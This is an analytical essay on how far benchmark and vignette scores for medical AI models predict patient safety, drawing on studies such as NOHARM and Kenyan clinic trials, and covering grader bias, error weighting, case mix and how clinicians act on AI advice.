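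The graders rarely reported that they couldn't judge an answer. Seven of the nine declined to mark at most 0.51% of answers overall, and Gemini 3 Flash never declined. By comparison, the typical physician declined to mark 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% to the hardest.

High overall agreement can hide a bias in one direction. In *ROUNDS*, human reviewers agreed with the model grader on 109 of 135 diagnoses, or 81%. But they confirmed only 46 of the 67 diagnoses it had accepted, and found one valid answer among the 68 it had rejected. If such a grader accepts 60% of diagnoses, the accuracy by the reviewers' standard is about 42%. Most of the disputed diagnoses were related to the right one, such as an associated condition or a more specific form of the disease. The rubric should therefore state how close a diagnosis must be to the right one to count as correct.

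Repeating the grading would not reveal that a grader is consistently wrong. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 122 medical students' case summaries using a six-part rubric. Each model marked every summary five times with each of four prompts. With the simplest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same marks every time (kappa 1.00), but only 59% of them matched the marks two experts had agreed on. Adding worked examples and reasons to the prompt raised the match to 71%. With that prompt, Mistral Large was less consistent (kappa 0.80) but matched the experts best, at 77%. These models are now older. The five runs also took place within an hour or two, so the study doesn't show whether marks stay stable when a provider updates its model.

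To validate a grader, clinicians should mark a random sample of answers from every model in the test, without seeing the grader's marks or which model wrote each answer. The tester can then report how many accepted answers were wrong and how many rejected answers were right, separately for each model because a grader that is too generous to one model can change the ranking. Some answers should be marked by more than one clinician, because the clinicians' agreement with each other determines how much agreement to expect from the grader.

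Using a second grader shows how much the results depend on the choice of grader. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examined 15 pairs of general-purpose models in which one was expected to beat the other. The expected order held for 12 pairs in every repeat run of the main grader, but for only eight pairs with every grader. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), adding test items doesn't reduce the variation due to the choice of grader and prompt, so an interval based only on the number of items will be too narrow.

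## What accuracy on these cases says about patient safety

A model can score 95% on well-made vignettes and still be unsafe in a clinic. Accuracy treats all errors alike, however harmful, and it depends on the test's mix of cases, which may not resemble the clinic's. The model is also tested alone, whereas in practice a clinician decides what to do with its advice, and the clinic may run a different version of the model. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026) warns that many claims of "superhuman" performance rest on narrow benchmarks that don't reflect everyday care.

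### How much harm the errors would do

Suppose two models each answer 100 cases.

| | Accuracy | Mild errors | Severe errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 90% | 4 | 6 | 148 |
| Model Q | 86% | 13 | 1 | 37 |

Model P is more accurate than Model Q but less safe. For the 68-year-old with pneumonia, a mild error might be prescribing amoxicillin for two days longer than he needs, and a severe one might be sending him home with dangerously low blood pressure. In the last column, a mild error counts as 1 point and a severe one as 24. Model P does more harm at any severe-error weight above 1.8, so the exact weight hardly affects the comparison.

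In closer comparisons, the weights given to errors can decide the result. If a moderate error counts 8 points and a severe error counts 24, a model with four moderate errors (32 points) looks worse than a model with one severe error. If a severe error counts 40 points instead, the order reverses. A tester should therefore report the number of errors at each level as well as the weighted total.

The weights 1, 8 and 24 come from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark revised in mid-2026. It starts from 100 cases in which a Stanford doctor wrote to a specialist for advice, ten from each of ten specialties. The team altered details to protect patients' privacy. Specialists then chose ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history, bringing the total to 1,100 tasks.

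Eight language models suggested good and bad actions a doctor might take in each case, and the team merged the suggestions into 4,249 actions. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

In one sample case, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to a cancer drug, and her doctor asks whether she can have the next dose. GPT-5.5 recommended holding the dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro described going ahead as reasonable, with a slower infusion and drugs to lessen any reaction.

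Across 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. A plan to do nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%. Doing nothing can only produce errors of omission, so about 37% of the cases must contain at least one action that the patient badly needed. If nearly all severe errors were omissions, the best system missed such an action in roughly 8% of the cases that had one, and the worst in about two-thirds. These rates are more informative about the systems than 2.9% and 24.6%, because most of the cases had no critical action to omit.

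Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, with a smaller share among the better models. This matters for supervision because a doctor can spot a wrong drug in a plan more easily than a missing test. But the scoring probably inflates the share of omissions. The language model that graded the answers often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. The scoring also leaves out any recommendation that isn't on the list of possible actions, so an unusual harmful suggestion could go uncounted.

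Wu and colleagues chose the weights to keep the ranking of models stable, instead of asking patients or doctors how many moderate harms equal a severe one. The weights are therefore reasonable for ranking models, but a weighted score of 80% has no direct meaning for a patient.

A high score on a knowledge test only partly predicts a low rate of severe errors. In an earlier version of the study, NOHARM scores had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.64 with scores on other benchmarks. Squaring those figures shows that the other benchmarks accounted for about 40% of the variation in NOHARM scores between models.

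The 1,100 tasks also provide only about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones, because results for versions of the same case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. With eleven versions of each case, this gives a design effect of 6 to 9.5. The team allowed for this by resampling whole cases when it calculated its margins of error.

Every model did worse on the altered versions, which Wu and colleagues interpret as vulnerability to irrelevant details. But they plot each model's worst score against the number of versions it answered, and a worst score can only fall or stay level as versions are added. Some of the decline would therefore appear even if the changes had no effect and the answers varied only by chance.

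### Whether the test cases resemble the clinic's patients

Suppose a model is right on 97% of ordinary cases and 60% of difficult ones. Its overall accuracy depends on how many of the cases are difficult:

overall accuracy = share of ordinary cases × 97% + share of difficult cases × 60%

| Difficult cases | Overall accuracy | Share of errors from difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 41% |
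| 20% | 90% | 77% |
| 50% | 79% | 93% |

If 5% of a clinic's patients are difficult cases, those patients suffer about 41% of the errors, even though the model's overall accuracy is 95%. The same model would be much less accurate at a hospital that receives difficult cases from many clinics. Testers should therefore report accuracy for each type of case, so that each clinic can weight the results by its own mix of cases.

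This adjustment needs enough difficult cases in the test. If the 60% comes from 12 right answers out of 20, the 95% interval runs from 39% to 78%. In a clinic with 1,000 patients, 50 of them difficult, the model could make from 11 to 31 errors on the difficult ones. No adjustment can account for types of patients that the test leaves out.

The proportion of patients who are seriously ill also affects how useful a model's warnings are. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* tests whether models flag patients who need prompt attention. Of its 900 synthetic patients, 640 (71%) are seriously ill. Suppose a model flags 95% of the serious patients and 20% of the others (invented figures). On the benchmark, 92% of the patients it flags are seriously ill. In a general practice where 2% of patients are seriously ill, only 9% of those it flags would be, and doctors who see about ten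 false alarms for every real one may start to ignore them. Cortico Health Technologies states that the scores don't show that a model is fit for patient care.

A different mix of cases can change which model looks safer. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. On ten scenarios grouped under "Golden Hour" (the first hour of an emergency), GPT-5.2 averages 0.7 and Gemini 1.3. On nine scenarios about harm reduction (lowering the risks of something a person will do anyway), GPT-5.2 averages 1.8 and Gemini 0.8. These averages are calculated here from the published scores, many of which rest on a single response. A clinic for people who use drugs and an emergency department could reasonably choose different models.

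NOHARM uses an unusual mix of cases. They come from outpatients whose doctors were unsure enough to write to a specialist, and the team chose clinically significant ones. Wu and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to hospital inpatients or straightforward visits, and that the harm rates do not measure how often real patients are harmed.

### Why local cases matter

Patients differ between countries as well as between departments. In a trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, 38% of the patients were under 18 and only 1.5% were over 55. Paediatrics isn't among NOHARM's ten specialties, and few patients at those clinics would be as old as the 68-year-old in the invented case. Supplies also differ, so a drug that is the right choice in principle may be no use to a patient whose clinic doesn't stock it.

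*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and 51 Kenyan doctors on 507 cases, selected from those that 145 Kenyan nurses had written from their own practice. The cases covered twelve areas, from newborn care to gender-based violence. Most of the doctors were in their first year of work. The models and doctors answered in free text, and six family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being told who or what had written them.

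| | Doctors | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25 to 4.72 |
| Little omission of critical information | 2.58 | 4.16 to 4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54 to 4.81 |
| Little unnecessary information | 4.28 | 4.25 to 4.35 |

The models also did well on local context, where o3 averaged 4.86 and the doctors 4.33. This is evidence that models trained mostly on text from rich countries can handle at least some Kenyan cases.

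The comparison with doctors is much weaker. The doctors wrote as if advising a nurse, and could leave out what a nurse already knows, while the models were prompted to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. The doctors' median answer was 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. The extra length makes omissions less likely and probably let raters tell which answers came from a model. The raters also often disagreed, with weighted kappas from −0.10 to 0.55 depending on the quality they were rating and the source of the answer. Mwaniki and colleagues caution that higher scores are not evidence of better performance in practice, and that a low score for a doctor may reflect a sensible adaptation to scarce resources.

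Real notes cause problems that even locally written vignettes may miss. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 consultations at the same 16 clinics, where staff could ask GPT-4o for advice from within the patient's record. In two cases, the model made errors that an American vignette would be unlikely to test for. It read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition", and it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that reading is unremarkable in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

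The reviewers found that 99% of the responses agreed with local guidelines, but 7.8% contained a potentially harmful recommendation. A response can agree with a guideline and still be harmful if the guideline is for a diagnosis the patient doesn't have. The paper attributes many of the inappropriate recommendations to poor tailoring to Kenya. Its counts don't support this well, since only 3 of the 115 harmful responses were classed as culturally or contextually inappropriate advice. The most common problem was an inappropriate medicine, which appeared in 54 of the harmful responses.

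### What clinicians do with the advice

The effect of a model's errors on patients depends on whether clinicians catch them. In a hypothetical clinic, clinicians working alone make 100 serious errors per 1,000 patients. If they followed all of a model's advice, they would avoid 80 of those errors but make 30 new ones.

| | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians accept 25% of the good corrections and 60% of the bad advice | 20 | 18 | 98 |
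| Clinicians accept 75% of the good corrections and 20% of the bad advice | 60 | 6 | 46 |

The same model, with the same vignette score, makes almost no difference to patients in the first row but removes more than half of the serious errors in the second.

The first row is close to what Agweyu and colleagues found in their review. Clinicians fully or partly adopted harmful advice in 67 of 115 cases (58%), but advice reduced an existing risk in only 22% of the cases where it could have. They concluded that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice.

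Clinicians may simply have left their notes alone, as they did in 62% of all consultations. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that most involved the model failing to object to something, such as a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. This kind of harmful "advice" appears in the final notes if the clinician does nothing, while beneficial advice requires a change. The asymmetry is therefore good evidence that a model can't help much if people rarely revise their plans, though it is only weak evidence that clinicians prefer bad advice.

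NOHARM includes a randomized study of the same problem. Each of 101 American generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional references, two with a chat window connected to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored higher when the physicians had access to AI, but still lower than the leading models alone, because the physicians often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice.

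Only 72 of the physicians sent a message in the chat window, and they averaged 1.8 messages per case. Wu and colleagues found a larger improvement when they compared plans written with and without actual use of AI, but that comparison isn't randomized, because physicians who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

The scoring may also favour the models. Language models proposed the list of actions, so an idea that only a physician would have had may earn no credit. Physicians may leave out routine advice they would give any patient. Combining two plans nearly always makes the result more complete, which the score rewards, and the raters ignored the cost of extra tests. The study shows that AI improves written plans, but it doesn't measure what happens to patients.

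### A trial with real patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) did measure that in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Their trial enrolled 9,691 patients at the 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients independently after a three-year diploma, to work with or without a new version of the GPT-4o tool. This version checked the notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal.

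Clinical officers with the AI tool wrote better notes. A panel of physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations and rated the diagnosis and treatment plan more highly in the AI group, with odds ratios of about 1.7. If higher vignette scores led directly to better patient outcomes, these better plans should have meant fewer treatment failures. In the trial, a treatment failure meant that, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

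Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

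Case mix probably explains much of the reversal. The share of patients whose clinical officer had the tool varied widely between clinics: it was 329 of 353 at one and 90 of 675 at another. If failures are more common at clinics that supplied more of the AI group, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. The adjusted figure is better, but it is still compatible with no effect.

The trial was sized to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could not reliably detect a much smaller effect. Bilal Mateen, one of its researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, roughly 14 times as many as took part. The paper's abstract describes the tool as safe, but its discussion notes that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. There were 14 deaths or hospitalizations in the AI group and 17 in the other group, and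 reviewers attributed none of them to the tool.

How clinicians used the advice again limited what the tool could do. The panel judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of those consultations and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 72%.

This trial doesn't test whether vignette scores predict outcomes, because it compared one model with no model. That test would need several models with different scores, each used on enough patients to reveal a difference in outcomes. A single comparison requires 139,000 patients, so nobody is likely to run such a test soon. A smaller study could check whether vignette scores predict the quality of plans in real consultations, which the Kenyan panel could measure with 2,000 records.

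### Which version the clinic runs

An accuracy score applies to the whole system that was tested, including the model, its instructions, any reference library it searches and the screen that shows the advice. The two Kenyan studies both used GPT-4o, but clinicians in the earlier one had to press a button to get advice, while the tool in the trial gave advice automatically and had instructions that referred to Kenyan guidelines. The 7.8% rate of harmful advice from the earlier study therefore may not apply to the version in the trial.

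In NOHARM, a prompt asking for complete recommendations improved the general models but made the specialised tools worse, perhaps because those tools already had carefully written instructions. Wu and colleagues also had people type some of the cases into commercial products. Where the same system was also available through an API, it always scored lower when the cases were typed in. The tests took place at different times, so updates may explain some of the gap, but a hospital shouldn't assume that the product its staff use matches the version on a leaderboard.

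For the NOHARM leaderboard, developers supply the connection used for testing. ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* asks them to keep it available for at least 72 hours during the test. The published score applies to the product as it ran during that time, and the developer may change it soon afterward.

A clinic can keep a private set of local cases and test each model update on them before adopting it. The old and new versions answer the same cases, so the clinic can use the paired methods for comparing two models. It should check for new severe errors even if total accuracy rises. It should also keep reviewing a sample of real consultations, because its patients and its clinicians' habits change as well as the model.

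### Are the tests out of date and too strict?

Developers can object that much of this evidence concerns models that nobody would choose today. GPT-4o was already old when the Kenyan trial appeared, and the five models in the vignette study date from 2025. The objection has some merit, and newer results do look better. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's own tool leads NOHARM with a weighted score of 86% and has severe-harm potential in 2.9% of cases. Phull (2026) reports in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that his company's tool outscored GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Both companies are advertising, but neither runs the benchmark.

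Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* reports scores for even newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, Claude Fable 5.1 71.1, GPT-6.1 Sol 69.2 and GPT-6 Astra 68.8, which are too close to rank. Llama 3.1 8B scored −116.6, worse than flagging every patient. Results for a small, old model are evidently a poor guide to how the current leaders perform.

But the objection only removes evidence of danger, and showing that the new model is safe still requires testing it. Newer models also don't improve evenly. GPT-5.2 came out more than a year after GPT-4o, yet it got the worst possible score for omission on one harm-reduction scenario in *IatroBench*.

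A stronger objection is that doctors also fail these tests. The review of Kenyan consultations found safety concerns in 37% of the clinicians' initial notes and severe or life-threatening ones in 9%. It found major concerns in 2.5% of the model's responses. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the notes may have been unfinished when the clinician asked for advice, but they give little reason to think the clinics were safe without help. One clinical officer told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask. Requiring a model to be perfect before such clinics can use it could lead to avoidable deaths.

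This is a good argument about whether to use a model, and it means a tester should compare how patients do with the tool and how they do with the care they would otherwise get. A vignette score doesn't show this, even when doctors take the same test, because the doctors may be working under artificial restrictions, as in Microsoft's comparison with generalists. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists studies in which models matched or beat clinicians and notes that most rely on simulated cases, so they don't establish safety in real care.

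A model and a doctor with the same error rate may not pose the same risk. A model's systematic errors affect patients in every clinic that uses it, not just one doctor's patients. But a developer who finds such an error can correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do for doctors.

### What a score can support

How much evidence a model needs depends on what stands between its advice and the patient.

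| Decision | What a vignette score can support | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Screening models for further study | Rejecting a model that fails | A checked answer key and enough difficult cases |
| Use under a clinician's supervision | Knowing which kinds of case need the closest checking | A study of clinicians with and without the tool, then monitoring |
| Use without a clinician | Very little on its own | Severe-error rates and outcomes for real patients, with the deployed version |

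Vignettes are most useful for ruling models out. If, in case after case, a model prescribes amoxicillin again after a full course has failed, a hospital has no reason to try it on real notes. But even a rejection is only as reliable as the answer key. When Cortico's developers checked the labels in an earlier version of their benchmark, 37 of 142 disagreed with their reference.

When doctors supervise the model, knowing which kinds of errors it makes is more useful than knowing how many. If it does well on diagnosis but often leaves out follow-up, the clinic can ask its doctors to write that part themselves. The clinic can claim that the model improves its doctors' plans only if it has compared plans written with and without the model on cases like its own. It can't infer from the model's score that its doctors will catch the mistakes.

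Without a clinician, every severe error reaches the patient unless the patient notices it. If a future model made no severe errors on NOHARM's 1,100 tasks, its true rate of severe errors could still be about 1.6% to 2.6%, because the tasks are variations on only 100 cases. This would be true even if those cases were a random sample of the clinic's patients. The Kenyan clinics handled 78,366 consultations in three months, and at that rate about 1,300 to 2,000 of them would involve a severe error.
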